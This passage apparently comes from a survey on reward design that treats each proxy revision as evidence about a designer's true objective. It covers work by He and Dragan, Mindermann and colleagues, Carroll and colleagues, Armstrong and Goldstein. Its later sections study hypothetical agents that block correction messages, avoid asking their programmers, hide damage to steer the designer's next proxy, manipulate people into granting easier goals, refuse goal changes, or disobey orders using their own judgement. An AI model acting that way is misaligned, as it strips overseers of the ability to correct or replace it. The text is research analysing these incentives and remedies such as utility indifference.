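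If the designer can't see an attribute, replacing the proxy may achieve nothing. Suppose the household designer can include two tasks in each proxy but never checks the garden and assumes it still gets 6 hours. Cooking and cleaning seem to be the most sensitive tasks until they have 6 hours each, so the designer keeps sending proxies for them, and by then gardening has no time left. The result is as bad as with a fixed proxy. The designer could discover the problem here by adding up the hours, but most things people care about have no known total.

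The designer also has to know the sensitivities. When the proxy has one attribute, only their order matters, because any proxy that increases with cooking time leads to the same behaviour. A serious mistake in the order can do harm. If the designer sends a proxy for gardening at (2, 4, 6) and the robot takes an hour from cooking, the utility falls to 3.33. Confusing two tasks with similar sensitivities does much less damage. At (3, 3.2, 5.8), moving 0.1 hours from cooking to cleaning, when it should go the other way, lowers the utility by only 0.003.

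A designer who knows their own preferences can still get the order wrong, because sensitivity also depends on resources. If cooking took the robot twice as long for the same result, its sensitivity would be half as high and would start out equal to that of cleaning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not study designers who are unsure of their preferences or make mistakes, leaving that to future work.

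Finally, the protocol assumes that the designer can always replace the proxy or switch the robot off, as Hadfield-Menell acknowledges. If the proxy rewards cooking, the designer might plan to stop the robot at 3 hours, but a robot that could block the next message could raise cooking to nearly 12 hours. The model rules this out by making the robot obey every message. An earlier section described a robot that lets a person overrule it because it is unsure what the person wants. The robot here has no such incentive, because it treats each proxy as the whole objective.

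Even a reliable off switch only prevents further changes. In the model, the designer can send another proxy and have the robot move the hours back to gardening, but a real garden may have died by then.

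## How can a designer's revisions be modelled, and which environment should come next?

In the household example, the designer noticed each problem only after the robot had changed the real world. Most designers look for problems earlier, in simulation or on a test track, where a mistake does less harm. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes the usual cycle. A designer writes a reward for a few environments and tests the robot in others until it misbehaves, then revises the reward to work in that environment too and continues testing. Throughout, the robot treats the current reward as the true objective.

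He and Dragan propose that the robot treat every revision as evidence about a fixed true objective and choose the next environment for the designer to examine. In their simulated driving task, this led to lower regret than testing in random environments or in the most difficult ones.

### A revision as evidence

A revised reward has to work in every environment that the designer has considered so far. After each revision, He and Dragan therefore update the previous posterior with the joint-design likelihood over all of those environments. If the designer instead writes a proxy for the new environment alone, the result is the product of per-environment likelihoods that Ratner and colleagues used.

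The two options can give different answers. Suppose the designer starts with environment A from the grass-and-gravel example and writes a proxy that penalises grass by 3 and gravel by 0. The designer then looks at environment B, where this proxy sends the robot across the gravel. β is 0.5, as before.

| What the designer does after seeing B | Probability that grass is costly | Probability that gravel is costly |
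|---|---|---|
| Has not seen B yet | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Writes a separate proxy for B (grass 0, gravel 3) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Revises the joint proxy to (grass 3, gravel 3) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Leaves the joint proxy unchanged | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The last row shows that not revising the reward function is also evidence. A designer who watches the robot cross the gravel and changes nothing probably doesn't mind it crossing.

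The joint rule raises the probability for grass to 0.91 because environment A enters the calculation twice, once with each version of the proxy. He and Dragan assume that each revision is independent of the earlier ones. The 0.91 is correct if the designer reconsidered the grass penalty while revising. If the designer changed only the gravel weight, the analyst has counted one decision twice, as with the copied proxies described earlier. With ten environments, the first would be counted ten times. Using only the final version, with all its environments, would avoid this and give 0.77 for both terrains, but would discard any independent information in the earlier versions.

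The earlier versions are also useful when a designer sees a new kind of failure and needs to add a feature, such as noise. He and Dragan's method then measures the new feature along the behaviour that each proxy so far has produced, and recomputes the posterior over the larger set of weights. This requires a complete record of proxies and environments. An old proxy that did not include noise can still be informative about it, if the designer could have chosen a noisier or quieter route in that proxy's environment.

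### Choosing the next environment

He and Dragan describe the process as a decision problem for the machine. The state consists of the environments considered so far and the true weights, which the machine can't observe. An action adds one environment to the set. The designer then gives the machine a revised proxy, and the machine updates its posterior.

The aim is to have as little regret as possible once the robot is deployed. If the machine draws weights w from its final posterior and plans with them in a deployment environment M, it should choose development environments that maximise

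E[ w*·φ(w, M) ]

where w* stands for the true weights and the average is over deployment environments and posterior draws. The machine can't calculate this, because it knows neither the true weights nor the deployment environments. He and Dragan replace it with an easier goal, which is to learn as much as possible about the weights. If the machine identified them exactly, it would have no regret anywhere.

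They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 0 bits for a certain belief and 1 bit for a fair coin. The score of a candidate environment is the expected fall in the posterior's entropy:

information(M) = H[w | evidence so far] − E( H[w | evidence so far, proxy for M] )

After the designer provides a proxy for environment A, the posterior over the four grass-and-gravel objectives has an entropy of 1.78 bits. A separate proxy for a second copy of A would lower this to 1.55 bits on average, and one for B would lower it to 1.48. B is only slightly better because a designer with β = 0.5 makes many mistakes, so a second proxy for A still gives useful information about grass. At β = 3, the copy would lower the entropy by only about 0.02 bits on average, and B would lower it by 0.99.

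This score doesn't depend on how much reward is at stake. If gravel never occurred in deployment, learning about it would be useless, yet the machine would still choose B. The method also chooses questions one at a time, although He and Dragan note that planning several together could work better.

To propose an environment, the machine scores 64 randomly chosen candidates using 500 sampled weight vectors that represent its posterior, which requires solving 32,000 planning problems. To save computation, He and Dragan assume at this step that the designer will write exactly the sampled true weights. Each proposal took 4 minutes on a cloud computer that solved about 158 problems a second in batches. Solving them one at a time, at 2.57 a second, would have taken about three and a half hours.

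### The driving experiments

In the driving task, a car on a three-lane highway has to move to the leftmost lane. The road also has two other cars, which drive at constant speed, and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, which measure speed, steering and acceleration effort, position in the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and leaving the road. Different starting positions give about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments, too many for a designer to check by hand.

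He and Dragan compared three ways of choosing the next environment:

- the one with the most information about the weights;
- a random one;
- the most difficult one, where difficulty is the sum of 1/distance over the other cars and the cones.

A simulated designer with known true weights answered nine proposals from each method. He and Dragan then measured regret in 500 deployment environments, as a share of the gap between the best and worst reward in each. The information method had lower regret than both alternatives, whether the designer wrote separate or joint proxies (p < 0.05). Its posterior mean also did better than the designer's latest proxy taken literally.

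The inference used β = 1, but the simulated designer was much less reliable, with a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, or 0.02 with five environments. The experiments used this noisier designer because the proxy otherwise approached the true reward too quickly. The method still worked, which suggests it can tolerate some error in β, at least when the designer's mistakes are random.

The method tends to find failures even though it doesn't search for them directly. Relative to average regret in deployment, the current estimate had higher regret in the environments this method proposed than in those the other methods proposed. This makes sense because a new environment is informative when the remaining candidate objectives lead to different routes, and the current estimate may well lead to the wrong one. In one proposed environment, the car crashed even though there were only two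 other cars on a fairly empty road. Choosing environments by difficulty score tended to produce crowded, repetitive scenes, often ones that earlier revisions had already dealt with.

He and Dragan also tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes of practice, the experts revised a reward over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, including speeding, collisions and leaving the road, in the deployment environments. Rewards designed with the information method led to the fewest violations on average.

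Companies often search for test cases by counting such violations. He and Dragan argue that this would miss subtle failures. In some of the proposed scenes where experts rated the car's behaviour worst, it broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, the car only just avoided a collision.

The method can propose only environments from the development set, so if none of them contains lava, it can't propose one that tests how the reward function treats lava. If deployment differs drastically from that set, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated, as He and Dragan acknowledge.

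### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A machine can also learn more from a single environment by limiting which rewards the designer may choose. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that books flights for Alice. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop. None of her attempts leads to a bad overnight flight, so she never thinks to penalise flying overnight, and the program later books a bad overnight flight.

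Inverse reward design alone doesn't solve this problem, because Alice's final reward shows which flight she likes best but not how she ranks the others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the machine offer her a small set of reward functions and ask for the best one. In the example, one option leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the first suggests she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight, if the flights are otherwise alike.

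If the designer is perfectly reliable, a single choice among four rewards has only four possible outcomes, while repeated choices between pairs can reveal the whole ranking, which has 24 possible orders. The small set also means the analyst doesn't have to guess what else the designer could have written, as the basic observation model requires. The alternatives are exactly the rewards on offer, so the normalising total is a short sum. The program plans a route for each reward in advance, so it does no planning while Alice answers.

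### How the queries are scored

Mindermann and colleagues also choose the question that provides the most information, but they calculate it from the answers:

information = H[answer] − E( H[answer | w] )

The first term measures the machine's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the machine knew her true weights. Suppose two rewards lead to flights that are equally good under every candidate objective. Alice is then equally likely to choose either reward, so both terms are 1 bit and the question provides no information. If the machine used only the first term, it would give this question the highest possible score.

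The formula always equals the expected fall in the posterior's entropy. For a designer choosing between the two routes in environment B, the terms are 0.98 and 0.68 bits, and their difference is 0.30 bits, as before.

Checking every possible question would take too long, because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 rewards from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues start with one random reward and repeatedly add the one that increases the information most, which requires only about 500 evaluations. This worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

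Rewards that differ in many weights can be hard to compare, so they also tried *feature queries*. The machine fixes most of the weights, and Alice sets the remaining one to three while watching how the behaviour changes. The machine chooses which weights to leave open and the values of the fixed ones. This resembles the slider task, but with fewer sliders.

### Gains over a single large choice

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a set of 100 flights with 20 features each and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After asking 20 questions, they planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments and measured the regret.

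One experiment compared asking a simulated designer to choose from small, random sets of rewards with asking for a choice among all 10,000 candidates, as in ordinary inverse reward design. The large choice was better at first, because it quickly reveals the best behaviour in the training environment. After as few as five questions, the small sets had lower regret, even though the designer repeated the large choice as well. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones reduced regret further and often identified the true reward completely. This advantage grew with time, because a random question is unlikely to target the little uncertainty that remains.

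The method could also learn true rewards with hundreds of interactions between features, although the designer answered questions only about simple weighted sums. This requires a posterior that allows for those interactions. When Mindermann and colleagues wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the machine became confident but had high regret in new environments.

The designers in these experiments were all simulated with a β of 0.5, the value the inference assumed, so the results don't show how the method handles a wrong β. The comparison of question sizes also assumed that people choose as well from a large set as from a small one, which is doubtful.

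Limiting the designer's options doesn't help with features that the training environment lacks, such as gravel in environment A. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to learn about these features, as He and Dragan later did. The two methods should therefore work well together. A new environment would introduce the gravel, and the designer's choice from a small set of rewards would help show how much it matters.

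### How often must a person correct the machine?

Neither method has a guarantee about the number of questions. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee in a simpler setting, where a machine performs a sequence of tasks. The reward in each task is the sum of a known reward specific to that task, such as points for parallel parking, and an unknown reward that the person applies to every task, such as consideration for other drivers. A car that optimised only the parking reward might park neatly but box in its neighbours.

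In each task, the machine proposes a behaviour. If its loss is more than ε, the person shows the machine the optimal behaviour. Otherwise, the person says nothing. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm for which the number of corrections is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln( 4√d / ε )

where d is the number of unknown weights. In the usual shorthand, this is O(d² log(d/ε)). With six weights, as in the driving task, and ε at 0.1, the person has to correct the machine at most 385 times, however many tasks it faces. Halving ε adds only about 58 corrections.

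The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, an oval region that contains all the weights still considered possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. When the person corrects it, the demonstrated behaviour must score more than ε higher than the proposed one under the true weights, but it scores no higher under the weights at the centre. The algorithm can therefore discard half of the ellipsoid and enclose the rest in a new one. With six weights, each correction shrinks the volume by at least 7%. The corrections must eventually stop because the ellipsoid always contains the true weights and a small region around them, so it cannot keep shrinking.

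The guarantee makes these assumptions:

- The unknown reward never changes, and it is linear in features that the machine can measure.
- Each unknown weight lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute feature values of any behaviour add up to at most 1.
- The person notices every loss above ε.
- The person always demonstrates truly optimal behaviour.

A revised proxy could replace the demonstration if it made the machine behave optimally in the new task. But one mistaken revision could make the algorithm permanently discard the true weights, whereas a posterior with a finite β would keep them and could recover later.

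The bound limits how many mistakes the machine makes, but not when it makes them or how serious they are. A machine that has worked well for years on similar tasks can still fail badly on the first unfamiliar one. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the machine learns the true reward. If all the tasks are alike, it may need only one correction and learn very little.

No algorithm can do much better on the worst possible sequence of tasks, because Amin and colleagues prove that such a sequence can force a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε). But if the machine can choose the tasks itself, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on d.

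Their proof uses a world in which the person can either stay in each state or move to a reference state, whose reward is zero. The machine adds a known reward for staying in each state and observes the person's choice. If the person stays, the total reward there is at least zero. Each demonstration therefore halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. With rewards between −1 and 1, four demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.1. When the machine has no control over the tasks, the guarantee for a world with six unknown rewards is at most 385 corrections. But like Amin and Singh's earlier procedure, this one requires more freedom to design environments than most designers have. The person must also demonstrate the best action in every state.

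Amin and colleagues also consider a person who demonstrates a single route instead of a complete policy. The person checks each action and, after a mistake, shows a good route from the state where it happened. Chance events make single routes less informative, so the machine collects a batch of corrections before each update. The bound then grows roughly with d²/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples it.

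### When a language model revises the reward

Language models can also carry out the design cycle, as Eureka did in the button-pressing task described earlier. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write 16 reward functions in each round, trained a robot on each one, and scored the results with a given fitness function. The next prompt contained the best reward of the round and a summary of how its components had changed during training. A run of five rounds produced 80 rewards and carried at most one forward from each round. Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

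Eureka doesn't use the discarded rewards as evidence about intent. Doing so would add little, because the fitness function already defines success and a discarded reward shows only that the behaviour it produced scored lower.

Some of Eureka's successors keep more of the revision history. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every reward in a tree, together with its score, training feedback and the reasoning behind it. The language model can combine parts of several good rewards, study the sequence of revisions that led to the current one, or deliberately write something different from earlier attempts. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of reward components. The language model reuses successful components and refines weak ones, and the system can return to an earlier version if a change doesn't work. Both systems use the history to find rewards that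 perform better, not to infer what the designer meant.

The same is true of most methods in this field. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists how 12 of them select rewards. Eight rank the rewards by a benchmark score, and some methods keep several candidates in a population or a search tree, but none of the listed selection rules is a posterior over true objectives. History still helps with the search, since giving the language model a four-turn history was one of only four design choices, of the 30 the study tested, that clearly improved performance.

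A system for the racing game Gran Turismo comes closer to using discarded versions as evidence. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, assume that no fitness function is available during the search. A model that can interpret video compares the trained drivers in pairs, and the system stores all these preferences, including those between drivers it rejects. In later rounds, it checks each new reward against the stored preferences and trains drivers only on the rewards that agree best. A rejected reward can therefore still affect the search through the behaviour it produced.

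The language model is given only the best reward from the previous round and a person's comments on that driver. The filter also doesn't measure how much two rewards disagree about driving on a new track when both fit the stored preferences equally well. The preferences could serve as evidence in a posterior, like the comparisons that Jeon and colleagues studied. But they come from a model's judgement of the driving, so any consistent mistake in that judgement would be repeated throughout the evidence.

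All the inference methods in this section also assume that the designer's true objective stays the same. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, drops this assumption. Their system rewrites a robot's reward after each remark from a person, who may correct the robot or ask for something new. In one example, the person asks whether the robot can start further back, then says "no, get it to the center." The system has to work out that the robot should still start further back, and that the "no" rejects the robot's performance rather than the goal. Across 116 such requests, people were satisfied with 86% of the results.

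At each step, the person also chooses among robots trained on different versions of the reward. Mindermann and colleagues use this kind of choice as evidence, but the system uses it only to select the next robot. Multiplying the likelihoods of all these choices would be a mistake if the person had changed the goal in between. Inferring the goal from the whole history would first require estimating which remarks were corrections and which were new requests.

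## How does planning on the whole sequence differ from following each proxy in turn?

Hadfield-Menell presents Bayesian inference over several proxies as a way to implement the dynamic incentive protocol, but notes that it differs from the original protocol because the robot optimises an estimate of the true objective based on the whole sequence of proxies, instead of following each proxy in turn. This affects what the robot does in a new environment and how it responds to a correction.

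A *latest-proxy planner* optimises the most recent proxy as if it were the true objective. A *whole-sequence planner* infers the true objective from every proxy so far and optimises that estimate. Both act as if no further proxy will come. An *anticipating planner* also predicts how the designer will revise the objective, and considers those predictions when choosing its current action.

### A third environment

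In the grass-and-gravel example, the designer wrote a proxy for environment A that penalised only grass, and then one for environment B that penalised only gravel. Suppose the robot now enters a third environment that has no proxy yet. It can reach its goal in 4 steps with 2 on grass, in 6 steps with 2 on gravel, or in 8 steps that avoid both. Each step still loses 1 point.

| Reward the robot optimises | Penalty per cell (grass, gravel) | Loss, grass route | Loss, gravel route | Loss, clean route | Choice |
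|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proxy | 3, 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | gravel |
| Latest proxy | 0, 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 | grass |
| Average of the two | 1.5, 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | grass |
| Posterior mean | 2.3, 2.3 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 8 | clean |

If the true penalty is 3 for both terrains, the three routes lose 10, 12 and 8 points, so the clean route is best. Only the whole-sequence planner takes it, and the latest-proxy planner has a regret of 2. If the designer had written the same two proxies in the opposite order, the latest-proxy planner would have taken the gravel route and had a regret of 4.

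The whole-sequence planner relies on the posterior, so its choice of the clean route can be wrong. If the designer doesn't mind grass, the clean route loses 4 points more than necessary. Averaged over the posterior, though, its regret is about 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the grass route.

The choice of route also depends on β. The clean route beats the grass route only if the mean grass penalty is above 2, which requires the probability that grass is penalized to be above two thirds. For gravel, the threshold is one third because the gravel route is longer. The posterior gives both terrains the same probability of being penalized, 0.77 at β = 0.5, but this falls below two thirds if β is less than about 0.26. With a β that low, which assumes the designer is less reliable, the planner would cross the grass, as the latest-proxy planner does.

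If the designer had written the second proxy as a revision of the first that penalised both terrains, the latest-proxy planner would have taken the clean route without any inference. The two planners differ most when each proxy covers only its own environment.

| | Latest-proxy planner | Whole-sequence planner |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier lessons | lost unless the designer repeats them in each new proxy | kept in the posterior |
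| Order of the proxies | the last one decides | no effect, if the proxies are independent |
| Unseen environments | applies the last proxy, including weights that never affected behaviour | uses all the proxies and stays uncertain about untested features |
| What the designer must get right | everything the robot may affect before the next proxy | the robot's behaviour in each proxy's own environment |
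| What the analyst must get right | nothing | the prior, β and the record of environments |
| A proxy that contradicts earlier ones | obeys at once | may need to receive it several times |

In He and Dragan's driving task, planning on the whole sequence of proxies led to lower regret than following each proxy in turn. But the true objective never changed, which favours a planner that retains information from earlier proxies.

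### When a correction contradicts the earlier proxies

Suppose the designer writes a proxy for environment A that penalises grass, and later replaces it with one for the same environment that doesn't. The latest-proxy planner immediately takes the 4-step route across the grass. The whole-sequence planner lowers its probability that the true objective penalises grass from 0.77 to 0.35. The mean penalty is then 1.04 per grass cell, so the planner keeps going around, because the expected loss is 6 points that way and 6.09 on the short route.

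If the designer writes the replacement a second time, the probability falls to 0.08 and the planner crosses the grass. But if the designer had previously penalised grass on five maps like A, they would have to write the replacement four times before the planner crossed. A designer who has just told the robot that grass doesn't matter may reasonably think it is malfunctioning when it keeps avoiding grass.

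Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which infers a person's preferences from all their orders does at least as well on average, at every step, as one that always obeys the latest order. This requires the robot to have the right model of the person and to act on the posterior mean. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake, in which case the latest order is the best action under every objective that remains in the posterior and the two robots behave identically. The less reliable the person is, the more a robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, although it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

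These results concern orders for single actions, which apply only to the present choice. A proxy also applies in environments the designer hasn't considered, so the latest-proxy planner can go wrong even when the designer has made no mistake, as it did in the third environment. This strengthens the case for using the whole sequence in new environments. When the designer has just written a proxy for the robot's present environment, the only reason to use the whole sequence is that the designer may have made a mistake.

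The argument for obedience is that the robot's model of the designer will be wrong in some way, for example because it lacks a relevant feature. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot obeys too much if it overestimates the person's reliability and too little if it underestimates it. According to Milli and colleagues, a robot that acts on the posterior mean may refuse even its first order, because its prior outweighs the order. A robot that acts on the best-fitting weights will almost always obey it.

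An analyst could also give replacement proxies a higher β than first attempts, which is reasonable if the designer wrote the replacement after watching the robot in that environment. With β at 1 for the replacement and 0.5 for the original proxy, a single replacement lowers the probability that the true objective penalizes grass to 0.06, and the planner follows the replacement immediately. It would follow a mistaken replacement just as quickly, so the analyst has to decide which kind of mistake is more likely.

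### When the designer's aims change

A proxy may contradict earlier ones because the designer now wants something different, rather than because some proxy was mistaken, as we have assumed so far. The whole-sequence planner would then average over two objectives that were each correct when the designer wrote them, and its estimate might match neither.

A simple remedy is to discount old proxies by raising the likelihood of each one to the power γ^k, where k is the number of proxies written since and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, each new proxy halves the influence of the earlier ones. If all the proxies are equally informative, the older ones combined never outweigh the newest. At γ = 0, the planner uses only the latest proxy but still treats it as evidence about the environment it was written for, whereas a latest-proxy planner treats it as the true objective in every environment.

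The analyst could also model the change, for example by assuming a 10% chance before each new proxy that the designer's attitude to grass has switched. The table shows the probability that the true objective penalises grass after five proxies that penalise it on maps like A, followed by replacements that don't.

| Assumption | After five proxies | After one replacement | After two | Replacements needed before the robot crosses the grass in A |
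|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 4 |
| Influence halves with each new proxy | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 10% chance of a switch before each proxy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 2 |

Both methods make the robot more responsive, but they also make it forget things that are still true. With halving, the proxy for A loses half its influence as soon as the designer writes the one for B. The probability that grass is costly falls to 0.64, and the robot crosses the grass in the third environment. With the 10% chance of a switch, the robot retains what it learned about grass after the proxy for B. But if the designer writes two more proxies for maps without grass, the probability also falls to 0.64 and the robot crosses the grass.

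The proxies alone may not show how quickly to discount older ones. A designer who removes the grass penalty may have changed their mind, corrected an old mistake or made a new one, and all three can produce the same sequence of proxies.

### Which preferences should count?

Even a perfect record of the designer's changing aims would not settle which of them the machine should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food, a latest-proxy planner would order the food. A whole-sequence planner might hesitate, but only because it was unsure what Alice had wanted all along. Alice wanted different things at different times, and she meant her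 first request to limit the second.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. The same action may then score differently under different reward functions. If no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, someone has to choose which reward functions count. The table lists the eight choices that Carroll and colleagues compare.

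| Notion of alignment | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at that step | encourages making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | those the person has at the end | ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | those the person had at the start | can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the machine | gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
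| Constrained real-time reward | current ones, but the machine may not change how they develop | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | current ones, looking one step ahead | still allows some harmful influence, and limits what the machine can do |
| Privileged reward | one set that someone has chosen as correct | someone has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | every set the person could have must rate the policy at least as well as inaction | may permit only inaction |

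A planner that never updates its first proxy resembles the initial-reward notion. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that optimised his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him working as one.

A latest-proxy planner avoids this if Derek can send it a new proxy. But a new proxy is not always enough, because the machine may already have changed what the person asks for. In another example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first and gives it a reward of −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further exposure 100. If Bob writes his next proxy after the change, he will ask for more. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that periodically relearning a person's preferences does not necessarily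 prevent lock-in.

A system that maximised the sum of Bob's rewards at each moment would lose 100 on the first exposure, break even on the second and come out ahead on the third. Planning only one or two steps ahead would therefore remove its incentive to influence him. But a short horizon can also encourage harm. Clickbait temporarily improves users' responses but erodes their trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Replacing proxies frequently, as in the dynamic incentive protocol, therefore gives only partial protection against this kind of influence.

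### Planning for revisions that haven't happened yet

Some anticipation helps a planner keep its options open or choose an informative environment. But a planner that can predict the next proxy may also have an incentive to change or prevent it.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains how this happens with a deliberately absurd example. An agent considers two sets of values equally likely to be correct, one that counts only cakes and one that counts only deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which values are correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

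If the agent asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Judged by the values the agent will have by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking. But if the agent judges its later actions by its present mixture of values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is then worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so the agent avoids the question.

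Using the later values doesn't solve the problem completely. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking now leads to a score of 1, while not asking still leads to 1.5, so the agent prefers not to be told. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would be just as eager to get the answer. Armstrong proposes ruling this out with a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For any values u, action a and fact h,

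E[ P(u is correct | h, a) ] = P(u is correct | h)

The left-hand side is the average probability the agent expects to give u after taking the action. An agent that already knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value only cakes now, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition needs the fact h because information can combine values with other facts. If the agent hears that the correct option is whichever is harder to produce, cakes and deaths may remain equally likely to be correct, but its expected score falls from 1.5 to 1. Without h, the agent would still have a reason to avoid hearing this. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

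### Does Bayesian inference remove the incentive?

Rohin Shah argues that if the true reward is fixed and the machine plans optimally under its prior, it can't expect to push its beliefs in a convenient direction, because Bayesian updating leaves every probability, on average, where it started. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a reply to Shah, objects that some procedures only look like this kind of updating. In its example, a machine starts with even odds on whether the true reward is for cake or for death, and then believes whatever the programmer says. The machine can rig the result by getting the programmer to say what suits it.

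The same could happen with proxies. In the third environment, the robot expects to lose 8 points per trip on the clean route. If the designer now writes a proxy for this environment that penalises only gravel, the probability that grass is costly falls to 0.55, and the robot expects to lose about 7.3 points on the grass route. If the robot scores its plans by the posterior they will lead to, it has a reason to get the designer to write such a proxy, for example by hiding the grass it has damaged.

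A robot that correctly accounted for its own interference would gain nothing from it. A designer who sees no damage might omit the grass penalty whether or not they care about grass, so the omission would not be evidence and the probability would stay at 0.77. But the observation model for proxies has no term for the robot's earlier interference with the designer, so an anticipating planner needs a richer model than the other two planners do.

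Shah agrees that a bad prior or updating rule can cause bad behaviour, even if the machine doesn't rig its own learning. Shah adds that the updating rule must distinguish between kinds of influence. A machine might persuade someone to try strawberries a few times until they become a favourite food, which seems fine. Forcing heroin on someone until they ask for more is not, although both change what the person wants. Forbidding all influence would be no better, because it would stop people from learning what they like.

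### Making the machine indifferent to replacement

A latest-proxy planner that starts to anticipate has a reason to block the next message, like the household robot with a proxy for cooking. Armstrong suggests compensating the agent for the change. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its score becomes

v − E[v if the switch happens] + E[u if it doesn't]

plus constants left over from earlier switches. Suppose the robot expects 10 points if it keeps the cooking proxy and 4 points from the gardening proxy if it switches. After the switch, its score is the gardening reward − 4 + 10, which is 10 on average. Since this equals what it would get by blocking the message, it gains nothing by interfering. To give "if it doesn't" a definite meaning, the message passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

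Armstrong proves that such an agent fully pursues u before the switch and v afterwards. This makes it a latest-proxy planner that knows about the switch but has no reason to resist or encourage it. However, it plans as if it would keep its current utility function forever. If the robot could cook five meals today or six tomorrow, it would wait until tomorrow, even if it knew that by then it would be gardening and would cook nothing. It would also let the whole garden die today for one extra minute of cooking.

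An indifferent robot has no reason to protect the channel through which new proxies arrive, so it might dismantle the receiver for parts or build helper machines that can't receive new proxies. Armstrong notes that a designer could add a preference for learning, but this would upset the balance that makes the robot indifferent.

### Giving future objectives a vote

The philosopher Simon Goldstein instead proposes that an agent judge an action by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it will have afterwards. His draft is based on Richard Pettigrew's work on choices that change what a person values. In Goldstein's example, a machine has made 500 paperclips and can either make 500 more or let people switch it to making 500 staples. Its present utility function gives each paperclip 1 point, and the new one would give each staple 10.

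An ordinary planner refuses to switch goals because, by its present standards, keeping its goal is worth 1,000 points and switching is worth only 500. If the machine weights present and future equally, switching is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so it accepts. It would accept only if the new utility function gives more than 3 points per staple. At 1 point per staple, the average would be 500 and the machine would refuse.

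The machine therefore has an incentive to seek whatever utility function awards the most points, and to manipulate people into giving it one. Goldstein considers two remedies, one of which gives a future utility function less weight the more generous it is. In the example, the machine is indifferent when the present function has a weight of about 0.89. At 100 points per staple, that weight must be about 0.99. Like Armstrong's compensation, this only makes the machine indifferent, and the designer has to calculate the weight from what the machine would achieve under each goal.

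Under the other remedy, the machine considers its future utility function only when judging actions that take little effort. Accepting a new goal from the designer takes little effort, but a long campaign of manipulation takes a lot, so the machine would judge the campaign by its present goal. As Goldstein acknowledges, this works only if people can make unauthorised changes difficult. The machine might also find many easy actions that each make a favourable change slightly more likely. Together these could amount to a campaign, though none would exceed the effort limit.

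Goldstein gives past utility functions no weight, because any weight would limit how far people could change the machine's goal. A whole-sequence planner treats old proxies as evidence rather than as goals, so enough new evidence can overturn them. The designer may still have to repeat a correction several times, and in the meantime the robot acts on an objective the designer has already withdrawn.
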